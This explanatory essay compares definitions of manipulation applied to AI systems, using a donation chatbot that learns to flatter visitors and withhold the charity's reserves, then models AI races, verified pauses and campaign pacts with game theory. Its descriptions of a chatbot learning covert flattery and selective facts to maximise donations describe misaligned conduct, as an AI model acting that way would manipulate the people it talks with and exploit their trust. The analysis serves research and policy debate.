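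The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different difficulty, which is how much of an influence has to be visible. Few smokers could explain the psychology behind the graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. If the alcohol industry turned out to have bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would turn to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Whether an influence counts as hidden therefore depends on what people would reasonably assume about it.

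Visitors to the charity's website know that the chatbot is asking for money, but they probably assume that everyone hears much the same appeal. Susser and colleagues judged the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's political ads manipulative partly because recipients were unlikely to know that the ads were tailored to them. By that reasoning, the charity is manipulating its visitors too. It could largely answer this objection by having the chatbot explain how it chooses what to tell them.

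Susser and colleagues also point out that manipulation, strictly speaking, occurs only if it succeeds, and success is often impossible to prove. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A pact would benefit from the same focus, because the parties could then judge a campaign by its conduct without having to show that it changed any voter's mind.

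A second family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal messages if they worked as well as people imagine, but it covers none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can still think about what to do. A looser version covers any influence that is not rational. This includes the pictures on cigarette packets when they give smokers no new information, and dressing up for a job interview. A pact worded this way would stop a famine charity from showing a hungry child. The parties could treat appropriate emotions as part of reasoning, but they would then have to decide which emotions are appropriate, which is close to the original question of what counts as manipulation.

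In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that those efforts fall short. This fits the chatbot's silence about the charity's reserves, which a careful donor would want to know about. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons come in many kinds, and that accounts like this are hard to evaluate until they specify which kind matters. The nurse, for example, has a moral reason to save children and a prudential one to keep her savings.

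Robert Noggle's account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of the standards they ought to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should be on what matters most to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he fills him with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of recent efforts to clarify the concept. Charm, nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples because they can be manipulative without tricking anyone, as when a teenager repeatedly asks for a new phone.

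Philosophers in this camp also disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle uses the influencer's own, so a fanatic who terrifies voters with a false story he sincerely believes is not manipulating them. Others use objective standards, under which an honest mistake could count as manipulation. Those who enforce a pact would need evidence of what a campaign privately believed if they used Noggle's standard, and someone to decide what is true if they used an objective one. The chatbot gives visitors only true beliefs, but it draws the nurse's attention to her own career, which has no bearing on whether the charity needs her money. If the charity's staff know her career is irrelevant, they are manipulating her by Noggle's standard.

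According to a fourth account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could say no, but it would be awkward. The account fits nagging and guilt trips well, but not pure misdirection, where the target feels no pressure. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others. The chatbot applies hardly any pressure, since a visitor can close the window without consequence.

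The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this leaves it unclear why we use one word for both. Noggle has recently answered that both work by inducing a mistake, since a person who yields to pressure acts against her own better judgement. That is doubtful in some cases, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may be judging quite well. Other philosophers have given up on a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them essential, and that no clear boundary separates it from innocent influence. If he is right, the parties to a pact should expect reasonable people to disagree about some cases, however the pact is worded.

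### Four axes for AI systems

AI adds a difficulty because a system may manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions of manipulation by whether they require an incentive, intent, covertness or harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence something if doing so would earn it more reward in training. To check, an evaluator draws a diagram with arrows for cause and effect, and looks for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the thing in question. For the chatbot, one path is:

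message → visitor's feelings → donation → reward

The chatbot has an incentive to change the visitor's feelings because the path to its reward runs through them. That path would not exist if independent checkers rewarded the chatbot only for describing the charity accurately. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing.

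Intent sounds as though it requires a mind, but Carroll and colleagues use it in a thinner sense. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They cite four conditions proposed by Hal Ashton, a co-author, under which a system intends a result:

- It could have acted differently. The chatbot could have left out the compliment.
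- It can observe whether the result occurs. The chatbot receives a record of each donation.
- It foresees that the action will cause the result. The chatbot would have to predict that a compliment makes a donation more likely.
- The result benefits it. Donations raise the chatbot's reward.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar test. Roughly, a system intended an action if it took that action when others were available and none of them had higher expected utility, given the system's own predictions and goals. Both tests are hard to apply to a language model because an inspector cannot simply read its predictions and goals.

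Watching how a system adapts may be easier. Carroll and colleagues suggest borrowing a method for identifying agents, which examines whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Evaluators could train the chatbot further on simulated visitors who give less when flattered. If it replaces the compliments with something else that brings in money, that is evidence that the flattery was a means of raising money. If it keeps complimenting everyone, it has probably just learned to be polite. The test is imperfect because almost any system will adapt with enough training.

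Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Evaluators can ask people what they noticed, but people misunderstand AI systems, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something. It is also unclear how much people need to know for the influence not to be covert. The charity's visitors know that they are talking to an AI system, but not how the charity trained it or how it selects facts.

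Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the chatbot, the nurse might have given nothing, given the same sum elsewhere, or read the charity's accounts and given it less. Whether she is worse off also depends on whether she is glad to have given, and people with different values will answer differently.

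Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four into a definition. They think covertness is probably necessary, but they see problems with either requiring or omitting intent. Some researchers avoid the problem of harm by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulative, since its whole purpose is to change pupils' beliefs. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take a middle course based on the same work, under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. The chatbot has the incentive and probably the intent, and it is partly covert, so it would probably count as manipulative.

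A true statement can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Researchers at Google DeepMind needed a definition of manipulation they could use to test models before release. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. A manipulator bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, whereas a rational persuader is open about their goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons.

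They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage done by the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, and by their definition all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the person changes her beliefs or behaviour to her own detriment. The distinction is useful for a pact because an evaluator can look for manipulative tactics in a model's replies before any outcome harm occurs. However, how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds, so process harm and outcome harm need separate tests.

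The definition is less clear about whether a manipulator has to subvert honesty, transparency and autonomy all at once. If so, a chatbot that never lies doesn't count as manipulative. But Akbulut and colleagues also allow that someone can manipulate by exploiting a bias without misrepresenting anything, which suggests that flattery could be enough. The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts is a weaker reason to call it manipulative, because in their experiments even the comparison group, who talked to no AI, read cards selected to favour one side.

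The appeal to autonomy is also disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers who claim that a technology reduces autonomy have to show it by experiment. A pact that made loss of autonomy part of the offence would therefore require evidence of that loss as well as evidence of manipulation.

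### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. The ban covers companies that sell, supply or use an AI system, but only if all of the following elements are present.

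**Technique.** The prohibition applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban covers a technique only if its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group. Because the effect is enough, the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. That conclusion is in tension with the word "purposefully" in the ban. One way to reconcile them is to require that somebody chose the technique on purpose, but not that they intended the distortion. A regulator could then act against a company whose system manipulated people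 in ways the company had not foreseen.

**Impaired decision.** The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and they must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Successful persuasion of any kind changes what people decide, so the impairment distinguishes the offence from ordinary argument.

The decision must cause, or be likely to cause, **significant harm** to the person who makes it or to others. This excludes most everyday manipulation. It may also exclude some kinds that matter greatly in politics, such as a message that shifts each voter very slightly. Akbulut and colleagues similarly worry that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

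The Commission published guidelines with explanations and examples two days after the ban took effect. Under them, websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, according to *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, a Reuters report in Foo. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The Act now has ten prohibitions, according to *Chapter II*, from an independent website about the Act. Amendments in 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns persuasion.

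Franklin and colleagues complained that Parliament's June 2023 draft of the Act left its key terms undefined. The final text still contains "purposefully manipulative" and "informed decision". They proposed to treat a technique as subliminal if people are likely to be unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effect on their judgement. They also objected that the Act protects only behaviour. An AI system might slowly change people's preferences, and the harmful behaviour might come much later, when it would be hard to trace back to the system.

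Their own definitions would also cause problems. They require an informed decision to rest on "full comprehension" of the relevant information and the alternatives, a standard that few voters or shoppers meet. They also require the absence of manipulative techniques. Any such technique would therefore make a decision uninformed, and the impairment element would add nothing to the technique element.

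The charity's chatbot is probably legal, because a visitor who gives €20 to a real charity has not suffered significant harm. Most visitors do not know how the chatbot influences them, so it might still meet the broad definition of a subliminal technique, and a regulator could argue that hiding the reserves impairs their decision. The chatbot might be illegal if it learned to find lonely pensioners and persuaded one to donate her savings.

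### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | Is the chatbot manipulative? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Visitors do not know that it tailors its appeal to them |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | Visitors can still deliberate |
| Bypassing reason, taken loosely | Yes | Flattery is not a rational influence |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Probably | It directs attention to things that the charity knows are irrelevant |
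| Pressure short of coercion | No | Visitors can leave at no cost |
| Incentive, intent and covertness (Franklin and colleagues) | Probably | It has an incentive, and its method is partly hidden |
| The same, with harm added | Unclear | Nobody can say what the visitor would otherwise have done |
| Google DeepMind (Akbulut and colleagues) | Probably, if subverting honesty is not essential | The flattery exploits a bias, but every statement is true |
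| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not prohibited | An ordinary donation is not significant harm |

Small changes to the chatbot would alter only some of these answers. If it told each visitor that it picks facts and compliments to suit them, the charge of hidden influence would mostly no longer apply, though Noggle could still object to the flattery. If it mentioned the charity's reserves but kept the compliments, the case under Article 5 would weaken further. If it begged visitors not to leave, it would start to look manipulative on the pressure account, even though it would be hiding less.

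The example also shows that much ordinary fundraising would count as manipulation under the broader definitions. A good human fundraiser tells the nurse about the child and the accountant about the costs. The main difference is that the chatbot can do this with every visitor at once and learn from each result. Susser and colleagues think close targeting makes manipulation worse but is not part of what defines it, so they would have to apply the same test to both, though they could criticise the chatbot more severely.

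### Narrow rules in place of the concept

Parties could instead ban a few specific practices and leave the word "manipulation" out of the operative text. This fits Anne Barnhill's argument that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation. Narrow rules also make accusations easier to settle, which matters if the parties are likely to retaliate.

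**A rule against false identities** would forbid posing as someone else. It would cover the fabricated video of Senator Ossoff talking about farms and the video of James Talarico reciting his old posts, since the man speaking wasn't Talarico even though the words were his. The rule would allow the charity's chatbot, open guilt-tripping, and a misleading selection of facts published under the campaign's own name.

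A broad version would also prohibit much legitimate speech. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American constitution under the name Publius. Dissidents write under false names to stay out of prison, and satirists impersonate politicians. The parties could limit the rule to impersonating a particular real person in a way likely to fool people. That would allow most satire and pseudonyms such as Publius, but it would also allow a campaign to present its messages as the opinions of an invented mother of three.

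**No undisclosed bots.** Anyone running an automated account would have to disclose that it is automated. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know several things about an AI system, including that it is there at all. This rule addresses its presence, but not how the operator trained it or how it chooses its words. The charity's chatbot complies by saying in its first sentence that it is automated, and can then carry on as before. A campaign could also get round the rule by having volunteers send messages that a model wrote.

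The parties could close that gap by requiring a label on anything written with AI, but the rule would also apply to people who use AI to translate a letter or correct their grammar, and to disabled people who rely on it to communicate. Readers might also learn to ignore a label that appears on nearly everything. A narrower rule would cover only accounts that hold conversations without a person approving each message. Even that would be hard to enforce, because a human and a chatbot can send the same words, so investigators would usually need the operator's records.

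**A company may not train a model to maximise how much it changes people's beliefs.** This rule removes a training incentive for manipulation. It is also the easiest of the three for an inspector inside an AI company to check, because the company's training records should show what it rewarded, and the inspector would not have to decide whether any particular message was manipulative.

Read literally, though, the rule would miss the charity's chatbot, which was trained to maximise donations rather than to change beliefs. It would also miss a social media company that trains its system to keep people watching, even if the system learns that angry people watch longer. Developers commonly train chatbots on the approval of human raters, which can reward flattery or unwarranted confidence. And a campaign could instruct an ordinary model to be as persuasive as possible.

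The rule would also forbid some useful systems. A maths tutor trained to correct pupils' mistakes is maximising belief change, and so is a public health chatbot trained to talk people out of a dangerous false cure. An exception for true beliefs would help the tutor, but the parties to the agreement would need someone to decide which political beliefs are true. They could extend the ban to training on donations, purchases and votes, which would cover the charity's chatbot. But it would also cover web shops' product recommendations and most online advertising, so companies would have much more to lose by signing.

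## Game theory: when an agreement holds without an outside enforcer

Two campaigns that cannot agree on what counts as manipulation will sometimes accuse each other wrongly. Game theorists can work out how many wrong accusations a pact can survive. They give each party a payoff for every outcome and calculate what it would do if it cared only about those payoffs. In models of AI races the payoffs are mostly guesses, so the resulting numbers are illustrative. The models are more useful for finding out what a self-enforcing agreement depends on.

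### The danger of a race without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and make no promises to each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

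A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But with n equally matched teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

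safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because a team gains little by cutting corners when capability decides most races.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

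| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by undercutting it. The other patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

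Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and building trust between them. In their model, it can be harmful for teams to know about each other's capabilities. Inspectors collect information, but they need not cause this harm, because they can confirm that a company stayed below a compute cap without telling its rivals how good its researchers are.

### Decisive races

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They modelled two states, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

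chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A lead of half a point wins 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and 99 percent of the time when m = 10. m is expected to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model, because a small cut in safety increases a state's chance of winning by more. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, this knowledge increases risk only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, states that have it run less risk than states that know only their own capabilities, which qualifies the earlier warning about openness. Frontier AI companies mostly improve on existing models, which suggests that decisiveness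 is fairly high, but nobody has measured it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, so an agreement has to give whoever is behind a reason to be careful too.

### Restraint through repetition

In these race models each party decides once, so nobody can punish a breach. Suppose instead that two developers decide in each round whether to hold back. If both hold back, each gets C = 2.5. A developer that secretly breaches while the other holds back gets T = 3.2. If both race, each gets R = 1.0. Both promise to hold back until somebody breaches, and to race forever after.

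How well this works depends on the weight d that each gives to the next round. At d = 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. The weight is lower for a party that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. A developer that keeps the promise gets C in every round, which adds up to C/(1 − d). One that breaches gets T once and R from then on, or T + dR/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

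C/(1 − d) ≥ T + dR/(1 − d)

Multiplying by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so even a party that discounted the next round by two-thirds would keep its promise. At d = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 25 and breaching it is worth 12.2.

Longer rounds make an agreement harder to sustain, though. A breach goes unpunished until others discover it, so if discovery takes two years, a round lasts two years and the parties give less weight to the next one. A known final round is an even bigger problem. A candidate who will never stand again has no reason to keep a pact on the last night of the campaign, and a rival who expects a breach that night has less reason to keep the pact the day before. Political parties outlast their candidates, so they are better placed to make such promises.

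Repetition also fails if a breach can win the contest for good. Let q be the chance that a breach gives its author a permanent lead, worth T in every later round. The condition becomes

d(1 − q) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

At d = 0.9, the agreement holds if q is at most about 65 percent. If a breach is certain to succeed, the left-hand side is zero, and patience makes a party more tempted to breach, because a patient party cares more about a lasting lead. Rivals who fear a decisive win therefore have to catch a breakout within the response window.

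### Gan's agreement with a clock

In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan asks how long two countries could sustain a pause on frontier AI under that condition. Gan derives the payoffs used above from assumptions about risk and power. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both countries is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause and share control equally, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that pauses while its rival breaks out gets 0.6.

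The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the other country, the follower, accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses in private whether to pause or advance. Evidence of a secret advance may turn up at any time, and more monitoring makes it turn up sooner on average. If it turns up within the response window, the country that paused can restart its own programme. Three conditions must be met for the agreement to hold.

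**The threat to restart must be believable.** A country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts.

**A breakout must be risky enough to deter countries.** A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. The expected payoff falls to 2.5, the payoff for keeping the agreement, when the chance of detection is about 32 percent. The same fraction appeared in the repeated game, where punishment was certain and the fraction measured how much a party had to care about it.

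**Monitoring must cost less than the agreement is worth.** Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that to inspect the other.

These conditions are modest at the start of the pause. The follower is six months behind the leader, but it would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help shrinks as the gap closes. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to uncover a breakout would have the required 32 percent chance of uncovering one within those twelve months. This monitoring would use up 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5.

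But each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat later therefore has more compute, although the gap in capability has not changed. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The faster a follower could catch up, the more monitoring the countries need. In month 18.9 of the pause, the time needed to catch up falls to 6.9 months, and the necessary monitoring uses up the whole gain from cooperating. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but neither would be willing to do the monitoring required.

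| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
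| The countries are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The figure for cheaper monitoring, 31.8 months, is the point where the game stops applying, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before it ends. Plan A calls for a pause of five years, much longer than any period in the table, so it would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute. Gan treats that growth as fixed, but an agreement could limit it. The MIRI draft would let its council cap the production of AI chips, which should slow the growth.

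### What Gan's dates depend on

Gan presents the dates as illustrations, and they are sensitive to the payoffs. If an open race would leave the leader with 55 percent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less by cooperating and the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control.

A 32 percent chance of catching a breakout is also weak security, because a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds only because a country that weighs the odds would not attempt one. A government that put a higher value on winning, or misjudged the odds, might take the gamble. By Gan's formula, even the most monitoring the two countries would pay for at the start catches a breakout less than half the time.

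Racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither country can improve on by changing only its own choice. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, even after signing and paying for inspections. The game shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect countries to achieve it.

Gan also has to assume that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

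A deadlier race can make an agreement harder to sustain, because it makes the threat to join that race less believable. The governments in the game believe that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but in the simulation the figure is 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than race, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

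Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on security features for AI chips, found the opposite, that more danger always helps. They give cooperation a value of 1, and both losing and catastrophe a value of 0. An agreement is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first cheat's chance of winning < 1

They suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10 percent for the risk of catastrophe. On those figures a country would need a 74 percent chance of winning before cheating paid, and they think quick detection would make such good odds unlikely. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 56 percent is enough. If it is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above one third, their inequality implies that cheating never pays, however good the odds. (The cut-off they state in the text is two-thirds, which looks like a slip.)

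The two models differ mainly over retaliation. Aarne and Petrie assume that a country always races if the other side cheats. It loses nothing by doing so, because they count defeat as no better than catastrophe. They admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Gan's model treats defeat as the lesser evil, so a race can be too dangerous for a country to credibly threaten retaliation.

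### What a vague definition does

Gan assumes that every finding of a breach is correct. That assumption might be reasonable when the breach is a hidden data centre, but it would be optimistic for a pact against manipulation.

Suppose that two campaigns promise not to manipulate voters, and that every month a panel reviews their messages. Let a be the chance of an alarm in a month when both comply, and b the chance of an alarm when one of them breaches. After any alarm, true or false, the pact ends and both go back to manipulating voters for good. With the payoffs used above, let V be the total value of the pact to a campaign that complies:

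V = C + d[(1 − a)V + aR/(1 − d)]

A campaign that breaches gets T this month instead of C but faces an alarm with probability b instead of a. It has no reason to breach if

(T − C)(1 − d(1 − a)) ≤ d(b − a)(C − R)

The left-hand side is the gain from a breach, scaled up when false alarms are likely to end the pact even if no one breaches it. The right-hand side depends on b − a, which measures how well the panel can tell a breach from compliance.

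With d = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent, the left-hand side is 0.13 and the right-hand side is 0.54, so the pact holds. But the first false alarm comes after ten months on average, and the value of the pact falls from 2.5 a month to about 1.79. The campaigns lose nearly half of what they gained from restraint, even though neither cheats.

Suppose the pact bans "manipulation" without defining it. The panel condemns honest appeals to emotion but passes some well-hidden tricks, so the false-alarm rate rises to 30 percent and the detection rate drops to 35 percent. The left-hand side is then 0.26 and the right-hand side is 0.07. The pact fails because a campaign that behaves well is almost as likely to be accused as one that cheats. At that false-alarm rate, the panel would have to catch about 49 percent of breaches for the pact to hold.

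A narrow rule can therefore be worth more than a broad one. If the campaigns banned only fabricated videos of an opponent, they might gain only half as much as they would from full restraint, 0.75 a month instead of 1.5. But with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, a detection rate of 50 percent and the same temptation to cheat, the narrow pact would hold and be worth about 1.64 a month, compared with 1.0 after the vague pact collapses.

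Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984, for firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether another firm has broken the agreement or customers are buying less. In their model, the firms respond to a steep fall with a price war of limited length and then return to the agreement. Weak demand sets off these wars, not cheating, but firms would cheat if a steep fall in price didn't lead to a war.

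The campaigns could also limit how long the punishment lasts. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate and a 50 percent detection rate, two months of open manipulation after each alarm is enough to deter a breach, but one month is not. The two-month limit raises the value of the pact from 1.79 to about 2.28 a month. A time limit would not make the vague pact work, because that pact fails even when the punishment lasts forever. Time limits also suit campaigns better than AI developers, since one developer might win the race within two months.

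### Punishing only those who promised

Another option is to punish parties only for breaking promises they chose to make. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model where two developers race for a prize. A careless developer works faster and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Developers tend to copy whoever does best.

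Suppose carelessness makes a developer 50 percent faster. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent, developers learn to be careful on their own. If it is below about 33 percent, they do better when everyone takes the risk. Between those levels, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads. A regulator that punished every careless developer would help in this middle range but would hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Punishing only in the middle range would require knowing the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

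Han and colleagues therefore let each developer offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty, but if one commits and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that imposes this penalty also slows itself. Developers have a reason to commit because some rivals are careful only with partners who have committed too. Han and colleagues report that the scheme gave socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race they considered, and that promises without sanctions were not enough.

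The case for leaving refusers alone is weaker if disasters hurt people other than the developer who causes them. In the model, a careless developer destroys only its own gains, so risk-taking can look good for society even when outsiders exposed to the damage would object. If outsiders bear much of the damage, careless developers who never promised anything are also a problem, and a voluntary scheme does not constrain them.

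### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

A leader might instead pay a laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this often fails. If the leader makes a single payment, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so they never make a deal.

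Under Stafford and Trager's proposal, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and in return the laggard does no research of its own. The gap stays the same size, so the laggard could always start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. The laggard also gets technology that the leader has already tested, so both have fewer accidents.

The leader and the laggard make a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the gap has to be two discoveries. When it is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When it is three, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it has little to fear. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader is then willing to share even when it is further ahead.

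The laggard might take the leader's knowledge and do research in secret. Stafford and Trager found that it sometimes has no reason to, even if the leader cannot monitor it at all, for instance when the final breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. In other cases it would cheat, so the leader would refuse to share. Some laggards may need no incentive to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

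The conditions in Stafford and Trager's model and in Gan's are hard to meet together. A leader shares only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, but a close rival needs less time for a breakout. A gap small enough to make two countries want a deal might therefore leave them too little time to police it.

### Promising to stop if the others stop

In Gan's game, a country that pauses while its rival races gets 0.6, and the rival gets 3.2. A conditional commitment removes the risk of pausing alone because it binds neither country until both have signed. When deciding whether to sign, each country is choosing between pausing together, worth 2.5, and racing together, worth 1.0, so two countries that would race only for fear of pausing alone should both sign.

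The common objection is that such a promise does not remove the wish to win. Once both promises are in force, a secret breakout is still worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for keeping the promise. The parties need as much monitoring as under an unconditional agreement. They also have to verify the condition, and a developer that wants to race can always claim that its rival has not really stopped. A vague condition makes that claim easier, as a vague definition does in the campaign pact.

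A party that expects to win the race may refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join an agreement as much like the decision to keep one, except that one side may start with a large lead. Under their suggested figures, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would rather race. They add that the country that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make cooperation more attractive.

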